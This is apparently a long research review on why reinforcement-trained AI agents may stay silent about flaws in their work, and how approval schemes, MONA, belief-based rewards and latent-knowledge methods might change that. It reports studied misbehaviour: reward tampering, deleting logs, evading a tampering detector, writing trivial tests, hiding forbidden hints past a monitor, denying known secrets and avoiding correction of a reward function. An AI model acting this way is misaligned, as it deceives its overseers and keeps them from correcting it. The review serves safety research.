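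### Disclosing, staying silent or tampering

Suppose the agent has written a flawed program and can do one of three things: disclose the flaw, stay silent, or tamper. Tampering means submitting nothing useful, which is worth 0, and pressing a button that adds 5 to the next score. The three actions start out equally likely. The policy is a softmax, which gives each action a preference number and turns these numbers into probabilities. The average update to an action's number, again leaving out α, is

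(probability of the action) × (its approval − the average approval).

The evaluator has u = 0.1, unless she has already found the flaw, and she gives tampering 0 when the agent asks about it.

| | Disclose | Stay silent | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval if she knows of the flaw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average update | +0.11 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Approval if she doesn't know | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Average update | +0.03 | +0.14 | −0.17 |
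| Average update if she doesn't know, without decoupling | −0.52 | −0.42 | +0.94 |

In the decoupled rows, the agent presses the button on a third of all steps, whatever the query. This raises every query's average score by about 1.67, so the gaps between queries stay the same. Tampering doesn't get the highest average score, whether or not the evaluator knows about the flaw.

But if she doesn't know, silence gains the most. Without decoupling, tampering would have gained more. Decoupling still leaves the designers slightly better off, since a program with an undisclosed flaw is worth 0.2 and tampering is worth nothing, but they wanted the outcome worth 0.6.

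Decoupling doesn't change how suspicious the evaluator has to be, either. The threshold is still u = 0.5.

### When the agent's own action gives the flaw away

So far the evaluator has learned nothing from the action the agent carries out. In practice, she may see that action before she scores the query. If the agent discloses the flaw and then asks about staying silent, she knows what silence would have hidden and scores silence 0.2.

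Let p be the probability that the agent discloses. Queries about silence then score, on average,

0.2p + 0.92(1 − p) = 0.92 − 0.72p.

The score for silence is below 0.6 only if p is greater than 4/9. Suppose tampering has died out, leaving only disclosure and silence. If p is above 4/9, training makes disclosure more common, which makes the evaluator better informed and lowers the score for silence further. If p is below 4/9, the reverse happens and disclosure disappears.

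An agent that starts with three equally likely actions is below the 4/9 threshold. Silence averages 0.68 at the beginning. Under the average updates, disclosure climbs to about 40% while tampering fades, but silence grows faster, and disclosure then declines towards zero. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents admitted the gap in 19.6% of their incomplete reviews. The 4/9 depends on invented numbers, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a prediction, but it suggests that an agent might well begin below the threshold.

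The evaluator learns something from the action that lowers her score for only one query. This violates the assumption that offsets are the same for every query, but here the violation happens to help the designers. Ordinary approval training has no such effect, because she sees only the report she is scoring.

### Deleting evidence

Decoupling works better against some kinds of suppression. Suppose a log records the flaw, and the evaluator reads the log unless the agent has deleted it. The agent can disclose the flaw, say nothing and leave the log alone, or say nothing and delete the log.

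In ordinary approval training, deletion works every time. The evaluator scores it after the log has gone, so it gets 0.92 and beats disclosure. With decoupling, she usually scores the deletion while the log still exists, because the agent has actually done something else. If the agent deletes the log with probability q, a query about either kind of silence averages

0.2 + 0.72q,

which stays below 0.6 until q passes 5/9. An agent that begins by deleting the log a third of the time gives both kinds of silence an average of 0.44, and training moves it towards disclosure.

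The arithmetic is the same as before, but when the agent can simply stay silent, the evaluator knows about the flaw only if the agent tells her. With a log, she knows unless the agent interferes. Decoupling removes the credit for interfering, but an agent that hides a flaw by staying silent doesn't need to interfere.

Uesato and colleagues discuss a related weakness, *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback only for queries about the same action. In the button example, pressing the button would add 5 points only to the feedback on pressing it. If the agent presses it with probability π, that feedback rises by 5π on average. At π = 1/3 the gain is about 1.67, enough for pressing to beat everything else in the example. At π = 0.01 it is 0.05, and training would still make pressing less likely. They therefore suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold as long as the agent rarely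 chooses such actions, but they leave the proof to later work.

Silence about a flaw behaves somewhat like a self-aggrandizing action if the evaluator would otherwise have heard about the flaw. Staying silent keeps her uninformed, which raises her approval only when she is asked about silence. Unfortunately, there is little reason to hope that this action will be rare, because leaving something out of a report is easy and common, unlike pressing an obscure button, which may take a strange accident.

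### What a query reveals

The wording of a query can inform the evaluator too. In the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, the instruction to discard error messages is part of the command itself. An evaluator who scores the command as a query, understands it and knows the odds will rate normal logging above suppression, whereas the log alone could mislead her into the opposite ranking. (Decoupling isn't strictly needed for this. Any evaluator who scores the command before it runs has the same advantage.)

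A silent report contains no such clue. The query "the program is finished and attached" reads the same whether or not the program has a flaw. If the query were "submit the program without mentioning the overflow bug", the evaluator would know about the bug and give the query 0.2, but only because the agent had disclosed the bug by writing it.

Designers could require the agent to describe each proposed action in full, including what it knows about the consequences. But unless someone can check the description, the agent still has an incentive to hide flaws, because it learns which descriptions score well, and a description that leaves out the bug scores 0.92.

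Asking about several reports on the same program is more useful. Suppose the evaluator reads all of them before scoring any, and the agent drew each one independently. A silent report then gets 0.2 whenever at least one of the others discloses the flaw. With m other reports, disclosure wins on average if

1 − (1 − p)^m > 4/9.

With one other report, p has to exceed 0.44; with four, about 0.14; and with eight, about 0.07. An agent that almost never discloses still gives her almost no information, and she has to believe the one report that contradicts the rest.

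Decoupling can also leave the evaluator with less information. Uesato and colleagues point out that approval may be harder to give when the agent doesn't carry out the query action, because the evaluator has to imagine what would have followed. If the agent actually submits a flawed program, somebody may run it and see it crash, but there is no crash to see if the submission was only a query. They mention possible aids, including letting the agent assist the evaluator and having AI systems debate in front of her, but don't test either of these.

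### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms in REALab, the 3D world from Kumar and colleagues. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also step on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting it ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

The distance between two blocks encodes each score. If the agent moves one block, it changes the next score, and if it moves the other, it also changes every later score.

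| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

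The reference agent received its rewards directly, so it had nothing to gain from moving blocks. Its 6% probably reflects accidents. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one. By that standard, the decoupled policy-gradient agent shows no sign of tampering for gain.

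Much of the reduction in tampering came from having agents maximise approval one step at a time, without decoupling. These agents no longer sought out the blocks, but they still tampered when gathering apples brought them close to one. The decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks even then.

An experiment by Uesato and colleagues suggests that penalising the silence we can detect may not train silence away. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering, and it missed no tampering episodes when tested on a standard agent it hadn't seen before. They then subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

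None of these experiments tested an uninformed evaluator. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, which scored each action by its estimated long-run value compared with the average action. Decoupled approval worked even though this network had not been trained to disapprove of tampering by moving blocks, which counts in the method's favour. But the network had learned the worth of every apple from accurate rewards. An experiment on hidden flaws would need an approver that couldn't tell sound apples from rotten ones. Proposition 7 implies that the decoupled agent would then learn to collect both.

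A second task gives some indirect evidence about what the approver's knowledge contributes. The agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and this time the researchers trained the approver to penalise tampering. With this approver, decoupling made little difference. Every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard RL. The plain policy-gradient agent had a slightly higher return than the decoupled one, 14.4 against 13.7. Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to the better approver.

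### MONA and the blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval in a simpler way. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It has no separate query, so the overseer scores the action the agent takes. The agent chooses the action with the highest

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, and the overseer must not base r^A on what actually happens afterwards.

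MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets unintended reward through several steps that wouldn't produce it separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and current rewards but none to influence later ones. They note that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In the running example, the report is a single action and silence about the flaw has this effect on the rater, so MONA trains the agent to stay silent.

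Decoupled approval can help when the agent has to prepare the concealment in advance. Suppose a failed test has left a record, and the agent can delete the record at one step and write its report at the next. The evaluator gives a silent report 0.2 if she sees the record and 0.92 if it is gone. Ordinary RL credits the deletion with the later higher score, so the agent learns to delete the record and say nothing. A MONA agent gets no credit at the first step for what happens at the second. If the evaluator has even a slight preference for keeping test records, the agent keeps them, and at the next step disclosure earns 0.6 while silence earns 0.2. The one-step training in decoupled approval has the same effect.

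Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox experiment is close to this. On a small grid, usually 4×4, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box, so it can get more by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with ordinary RL learns to do this. The MONA agent doesn't, because blocking the camera takes time now and increases reward only later. When the researchers started the agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training made it unlearn this behavior.

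Here too the approval was based on the right answer. The researchers first computed the best policy for an ideal reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. They used that policy's estimates of future reward as the approval. Adding random noise to the estimates made the fully myopic agent less competent. Even with a lot of noise, though, some planning horizon still gave good performance without hacking. But random noise is a much milder defect than an error that always favours the same action.

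An experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash comes closer to a real blind spot. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same scores but kept writing varied tests, and its programs did better on hidden tests.

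The rater's blind spot did no harm there because weak tests increased the agent's reward only at the next step, whereas a hidden flaw increases it immediately. Farquhar and colleagues mention such a case in this environment, where the agent could write code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. MONA doesn't prevent this, and they recommend combining it with better oversight of single steps.

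### Should approval depend on what happens next?

Outcomes can reveal a hidden flaw, since a flawed program may fail in use, but MONA's approval must not depend on them. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a task in which a model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. The data are rigged so that nationality predicts the correct answer perfectly, but a monitor penalises any mention of it. With ordinary RL, but not with MONA, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing similar finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

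They then replaced the approval of each summary with the result of an actual loan decision by a frozen copy of a model. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the agent can no longer coordinate with its future self. The hints still came back, because the agent had learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model.

In a shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot misled people less when its evaluator learned the outcome before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this approach addresses a single-step problem, but they argue that feedback based on outcomes invites multi-step hacks. They expect foresight combined with better oversight to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. They thought their foresight-based method, MONA, was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and a designer whose main problem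 is unreported bugs may reasonably prefer feedback based on outcomes.

They also list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. At the other end, she plays out everything that follows and calculates approval from the final reward, which is ordinary RL. In between, she could consult a better-informed predictor, such as a prediction market. For the loan task, they warn that traders might notice the hidden hints and correctly predict a high reward without telling her that anything was wrong, and she would then approve the hack.

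Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test the effects of constructing approval in different ways. The original team's released results show hacking in 91.5% of cases for ordinary RL and 0% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The difference between the two probabilities served as the approval.

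The best of these agents never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, and most of the settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. It is even weaker evidence about hidden flaws, because one of the two classifiers had learned specifically to recognise hacking.

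## Does current-reward-function optimisation remove the incentive to hide flaws?

An agent that scores its plans with its current reward function gains nothing by making its future reward function easier to satisfy. It can still gain by hiding a flaw in its work, because silence changes only the information that goes into the reward function, not the function itself. If the flaw is in the reward function, one version of the design gives the agent a new reason not to report it.

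### Scoring the future with today's function

Schmidhuber ran into the tampering problem while designing Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. Such a program could give itself the maximum reward. His solution was to have the program score simulated futures with its current reward function.

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, Θ_t is the reward function in force at time t, and R(S_t; Θ) is the reward that a function Θ gives to the state S_t. At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise the expected value of

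R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

where m is the last step. With current-reward-function optimisation, the agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

Replacing Θ_{k+1} with a function that gives everything the maximum reward would raise the first sum. It has no direct effect on the second, which doesn't contain Θ_{k+1}. The agent can't change Θ_k either, since that function was in place before it acted.

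There could still be an indirect effect. Everitt and colleagues look for these with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. For a standard agent, one such path is A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂: the first action changes the reward function, which changes the next reward. The new design removes the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂, but a longer path remains:

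A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The agent will choose its second action using Θ₂, and that action affects a state that Θ₁ scores today. So it may matter to the agent now which function it follows later. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for this, and name them after time inconsistency (TI), the tendency to change course when the reward function changes:

- A *TI-considering* agent predicts that it will follow whatever function is in force later. It works out its last action first and then reasons backwards to the present.
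- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always follow today's function, even though it won't if the function changes. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so no path through Θ₂ is left.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, are TI-considering, while Q-learning may be TI-ignoring.

Their results rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

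- It is *private*, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. This fails if, for instance, an agent can change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it carries no information about what will happen next. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force then.

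Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function, but no other instrumental goal concerning it. The first and third assumptions alone imply that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

Privacy is a doubtful assumption when the reward function is a person's judgement, because that judgement can affect the world as well as the score. In the running example, the evaluator puts a program into use if she thinks it is sound and has it repaired if she knows about a flaw. The assumption fits an automatic scorer much better, provided nobody consults it for anything else.

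### When the flaw is in the work

The design also keeps the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, which an agent needs to earn reward by doing its job. The agent's report is part of the state, so silence can also affect reward through this path. Whether silence increases reward depends on what the current reward function takes as input.

As written, R(S_t; Θ_k) takes the whole state as input. If the function has access to everything and values it correctly, a program with an undisclosed flaw scores 0.2 and one with a disclosed flaw scores 0.6, so the agent discloses the flaw. But a standard agent with the same reward function would also disclose it. Full information therefore removes the incentive to hide flaws in this case, whether the agent optimises today's reward function or tomorrow's.

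If the reward function takes only what the evaluator sees as input, silence scores 0.92 at u = 0.1. The agent correctly predicts what will happen if it discloses the flaw and if it stays silent, scores both outcomes with the current reward function, and does not disclose the flaw.

A reward model trained on the evaluator's scores falls somewhere between these cases. If designers give it the full source code, which the evaluator never read, it could in principle distinguish flawed programs from sound ones. But it is trained to predict her scores, and she gave silently flawed programs 0.92, so the model that best fits her scores also assigns them 0.92.

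| What today's reward function uses | Silence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The full state, correctly valued | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only what the evaluator sees | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| The full state, with values learned from her scores | 0.92 | 0.6 |

In practice, a reward model may not reproduce all the errors in her scores. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. But they expect systematic errors to survive, because a simple rule that reproduces them greatly improves the fit. "No reported flaw means a good program" is a very simple rule, so a reward model would probably learn it.

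A TI-considering agent also has a reason to protect the reward model's mistake. Suppose it has written two flawed programs and will deliver one now and one later. If it discloses the first flaw, the designers will notice that their reward model overrates silence and retrain it, and the agent would then disclose the second flaw too. The current reward function scores disclosing both flaws at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and staying silent about both at 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84. A TI-ignoring agent expects to stay silent about the second flaw either way, so it values disclosing the first at 0.6 + 0.92 = 1.52. Hiding the first flaw therefore gains the TI-considering agent 0.64, twice the 0.32 that the TI-ignoring agent expects to gain.

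### When the flaw is in the reward function

The rocks-and-diamonds grid isolates this second motive. Its initial reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond until the agent corrects it by visiting the user. A standard agent tampers with the function so that rocks and diamonds both earn +1 and then collects everything.

To simplify, suppose that the agent makes two deliveries, each counted once, and that visiting the user means reporting the flaw. If the agent avoids the user, it delivers two rocks, and today's function gives 1 + 1 = 2. If it reports the flaw after the first delivery, the corrected function leads it to deliver a diamond next, and today's function gives 1 − 1 = 0. By the designers' standard, the two outcomes are worth −2 and 0.

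A TI-considering agent therefore stays silent. Everitt and colleagues find the same in the full grid. There, this agent gathers rocks and avoids the tiles that alter its reward function, but it also avoids the user, so nobody can correct the function.

A TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver two rocks whether or not it reports the flaw, so it values both options at 2. In the original grid, the user is standing on its direct route, so it meets her and then gathers diamonds as intended. But this good result depends on where she stands. If reaching her requires a detour that reduces the agent's reward by c, reporting is worth 2 − c, and the agent does better by staying silent whenever c is above zero.

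A coding agent could face the same choice if it noticed that the tests used to score its work don't include an empty input. If it reports the gap, the designers will add the missing test, and the agent will then spend time on a case that today's tests don't reward. A TI-considering agent counts that time as a loss. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't foresee it, but reporting the gap still takes a little effort and earns no reward.

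Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent is clearly better for hidden flaws because it doesn't resist correction, but the user has to find the flaw herself.

### No reason to hide is not a reason to tell

The result for TI-ignoring agents shows only that a motive is absent. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the same gap in older proposals for agents that let people shut them down. One, *utility indifference*, compensates the agent for a shutdown instruction so that it has no incentive to influence whether the instruction comes. But the agent also has no incentive to make sure the instruction is the right one. A later version, *causal indifference*, gives the agent a reason to prepare for any instruction it might receive,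 but still no reason to inform the person properly.

Carey and Everitt propose a stronger requirement. The agent must obey a shutdown request, shutting it down must do no harm on average, and the agent must ensure that the person is *vigilant*. She is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected value than continuing, given what she knows and how the agent really behaves. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for her.

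Even this allows the agent to stay silent about flaws. Suppose the agent in the running example hides every flaw, and stopping it is worth 0. The programs it delivers without a reported flaw are worth 0.76 on average, so the evaluator is right to let it continue, and she counts as vigilant although she never hears about a flaw. The guarantee holds because 0.76 is above 0, but an agent that disclosed its flaws would deliver 0.88.

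### Rewards based on the whole history

Everitt and colleagues treat misleading input as a separate problem that needs its own solutions. One is to base the reward on the full history of observations and actions,

R(O₁, A₁, …, O_t, A_t; Θ_t).

A reward function with this record can check whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same history in the same way. So if some such policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only for following it. In a small version of the grid where the agent can tape fake diamonds to its view, this function gives reward only if the agent steps up, then right, and then stops.

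A full history helps most with hidden flaws when the flaw appears in it. If the record contains a failed test and the report doesn't mention it, a reward function that reads both can give a reward of 0.2. Smyth and colleagues caught incomplete reviews in much this way. But an agent may notice a flaw by thinking about its code, and the reward function would then have to find the bug itself. Such a function exists mathematically, but nobody may be able to write it. Everitt and colleagues say that a function which rewards a single policy is no use in practice, because it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

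They also assume, for simplicity, that the agent and the reward function receive the same observations. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to a shared camera therefore spoils a view it may need for planning. If the agent has separate observations, it can corrupt the reward function's observations without corrupting its own, so the incentive to tamper is stronger.

An agent with a hidden flaw is in that stronger position because it knows about the flaw, while the evaluator has only the report. The agent loses no information by keeping her uninformed. If the reward function had access to everything the agent observed, the evaluator would have the same raw evidence as the agent, though she might still not understand what it meant.

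### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

The other solution is to reward the agent according to what *it* believes about the world. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to a thought experiment about a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent rewarded for its observations would use the box. Hibbard instead has the agent learn a model of its environment, and computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model.

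In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent normally observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. The variables follow a pattern, so observing two helps with the third, but the pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. If the agent believes that the third variable is "yes" with probability p, its expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p. Using the delusion box would cut it off from the evidence and push p towards one half, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard proves this only for this example, and he notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would place no extra value on continued observation.

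Everitt and colleagues combine this idea with current-reward-function optimisation. The reward becomes R(B_t; Θ_k), where B_t is the agent's *belief state*, the summary of past observations and actions that it uses to make predictions.

In the running example, let the belief state list the agent's probabilities for "flawless", "flaw repaired" and "flaw still there". If the agent notices a flaw and stays silent, its belief state is (0, 0, 1), and a reward function based on those probabilities gives 0.2. If it discloses the flaw and someone repairs it, the belief state becomes (0, 1, 0), and the reward is 0.6. The reward no longer depends on the evaluator's suspicion, and the agent's own knowledge of the flaw lowers it even if nobody else ever finds out.

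This looks easy in the example because the three numbers are labelled. In a trained neural network, the belief state is a long list of unlabelled activations. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that read the running example's list backwards would treat (0, 0, 1) as a flawless program and give silence the full score of 1.

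"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" concludes that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs accurately. If the function mistakes some bad belief states for good ones, an agent could collect undeserved reward by steering itself into one of them. A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no instrumental goal to influence its own predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. The relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs should then, in principle, be stable enough to interpret.

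The belief state must also contain the flaw. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent a flaw only if the flaw could show up in one of them. A bug that might crash the program meets this condition, but an invented reference that nobody will ever look up may not.

Hibbard foresaw part of the difficulty. His designers have to write a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" before the agent has learned its model. He assumes that suitable algorithms exist to match the specification to a structure in that model, and accepts that an agent may fail if there is no match. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion, and concludes from an example that basing utility on states does not rule this out. The paper therefore bases its own argument on utility functions that ignore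 self-delusion and depend only on the inner state of the agent's world model. Hibbard considers his proposal different in spirit, according to a footnote in the paper, but a similar argument seems to apply to both.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers call the problem of interpreting a model's beliefs *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video, the AI must in some sense have worked out what would really happen to the diamond.

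They would like to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the AI's internal state. People can supply correct answers only in situations they understand. Two very different reporters could learn to give those answers:

- The *direct translator* converts what the AI has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

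The two agree on the training questions, so training doesn't favour either one. If people make even a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

If asked whether the program in the running example has a flaw, a direct translator would answer yes, which leads to a reward of 0.2. A human simulator would give the evaluator's probability of a flaw, 0.1, which leads to a reward of 0.92. Training a reward model on the evaluator's scores pushes it towards becoming a human simulator, so letting it read the agent's internal state wouldn't solve the problem unless its training also changed.

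The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a family of proposals that reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the AI's internal state. In the counterexample, a reporter earns this reward without being more honest. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

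These counterexamples concern the worst case, and some results suggest that real language models are easier to read. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing her gender. In every setting, the techniques that worked best were based on writing the beginning of a response and letting the model finish it, which requires no access to its internal state.

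However, many classifiers built to detect lies failed a test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). The paper asked models to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so only false statements followed the instruction.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports the most informative of these tests. Earlier researchers had often trained a model to say something false without showing that it still believed the opposite. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief, and checked in each model's written reasoning that it knew what it was hiding. They then tried four detectors. Three used the model's activations or output probabilities, and the fourth was a language model that read the written reasoning.

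When the researchers merely prompted models to lie, the first three detectors reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful as one tool in an audit.

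Using such a detector to compute rewards would be harder still, because training would then favour beliefs that the detector misreads. Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, but call doing so an important next step. A silent report also gives a lie detector nothing to assess, so someone would have to ask the agent whether it left anything out and then judge the answer.

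Harris and colleagues try to use a model's latent knowledge without reading its beliefs. During training, they tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. Afterwards, they tell it that the evaluator is better than any in training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. When the prompt later described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the false-positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Three of the nine training runs showed no improvement.

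The method might carry over to hidden flaws, but in the experiment the model had already practised honesty with the less suggestible evaluators, because honesty earned more reward whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1. The running example would have this advantage only if training included some evaluators whose u was above 0.5. If every evaluator were as trusting as the one with u = 0.1, the model would have to infer from their descriptions alone that a fully informed evaluator would prefer disclosure.

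The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, now hopes to explain how a network produces its behaviour in enough detail to predict what it will do in new situations. In *returning to arc*, a 2026 post about resuming leadership of the centre, Paul Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the part of the plan most relevant to hidden flaws, is less developed. It would flag an output that scores well for the wrong reasons, such as a program that earns 0.92 because nobody knows about its flaw. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, says that nobody has yet formulated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also says that an aligned AI must distinguish making the world good from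 making the user *think* it is good, and that this requires decoupled feedback. The intended standard is the user's eventual judgement, which can account for a hidden flaw only if she finds out about it.

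## What would make disclosure pay better than silence?

An agent does better by disclosing a flaw than by hiding it if inspections catch enough hidden flaws, or if the agent can prove that its good work is good. A separate reward for honesty can also get an agent to admit a flaw when asked, though the agent still gains by leaving the flaw out of its main report. Making the evaluator more suspicious works badly on its own, because an evaluator who can't see flaws has to distrust good work as much as bad.

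### Paying for explanations

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, has also written about the *informed oversight problem*, which is how an overseer can judge an agent that knows more than she does. Showing her everything the agent sees may not be enough, because she may not understand it. For example, someone watching the raw bits leaving a computer can hardly tell whether a program is leaking a password.

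Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses one of Christiano's ideas for solving the informed oversight problem. The agent explains each action and is trained to maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders sees a difficulty when a good explanation lowers the evaluation.

Disclosing a flaw is such a case. In the running example at u = 0.1, disclosure lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.6, so the bonus for an informative explanation must exceed 0.32.

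But flawless programs also score only 0.92. If the evaluator adds a bonus of 0.4 for admitting a flaw, a program with a disclosed flaw scores 1, and the agent scores higher by writing flawed programs and admitting the flaws than by writing flawless ones. Any bonus large enough to make admitting a flaw score higher than silence has this effect if only admissions receive it. The designers could give flawless programs the bonus too, but then the evaluator needs a way to tell a true report of "no flaws" from a false one.

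### Suspicion

Suspicion has the same defect. Disclosure beats silence once u is above 0.5, but at that point a flawless program also scores less than one with a disclosed flaw. (The agent may also waste effort on reassuring her, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe.)

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly wouldn't need to be so suspicious, because her scores would be right on average. Lang and colleagues prove this by rearranging a sum. Her score for each observation is the average value of the runs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the policy makes them. Averaging those scores over all possible observations, weighted by how likely each one is, counts each run as often as it occurs, which gives the true average.

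Honesty therefore wins if she compares whole policies. But the comparison looks quite different to an agent that has just found a flaw and has to decide what to do about it:

| Share of flaws hidden | Correct u | Score if no flaw reported | Average score of the policy | Gain from hiding one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

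Every increase in hiding makes the policy worse, yet hiding any one flaw always brings a gain, because most of the resulting loss falls on other programs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs have flaws and an honest agent starts to hide three of them. Those three programs gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. Once the evaluator has adjusted her beliefs, all 703 programs without a reported flaw lose about 0.0034 each, or 2.4 in total. Ordinary training credits the 1.2 to the reports that hid flaws, but spreads the 2.4 over all 703 programs, most of which are flawless, so no update counts that loss against hiding.

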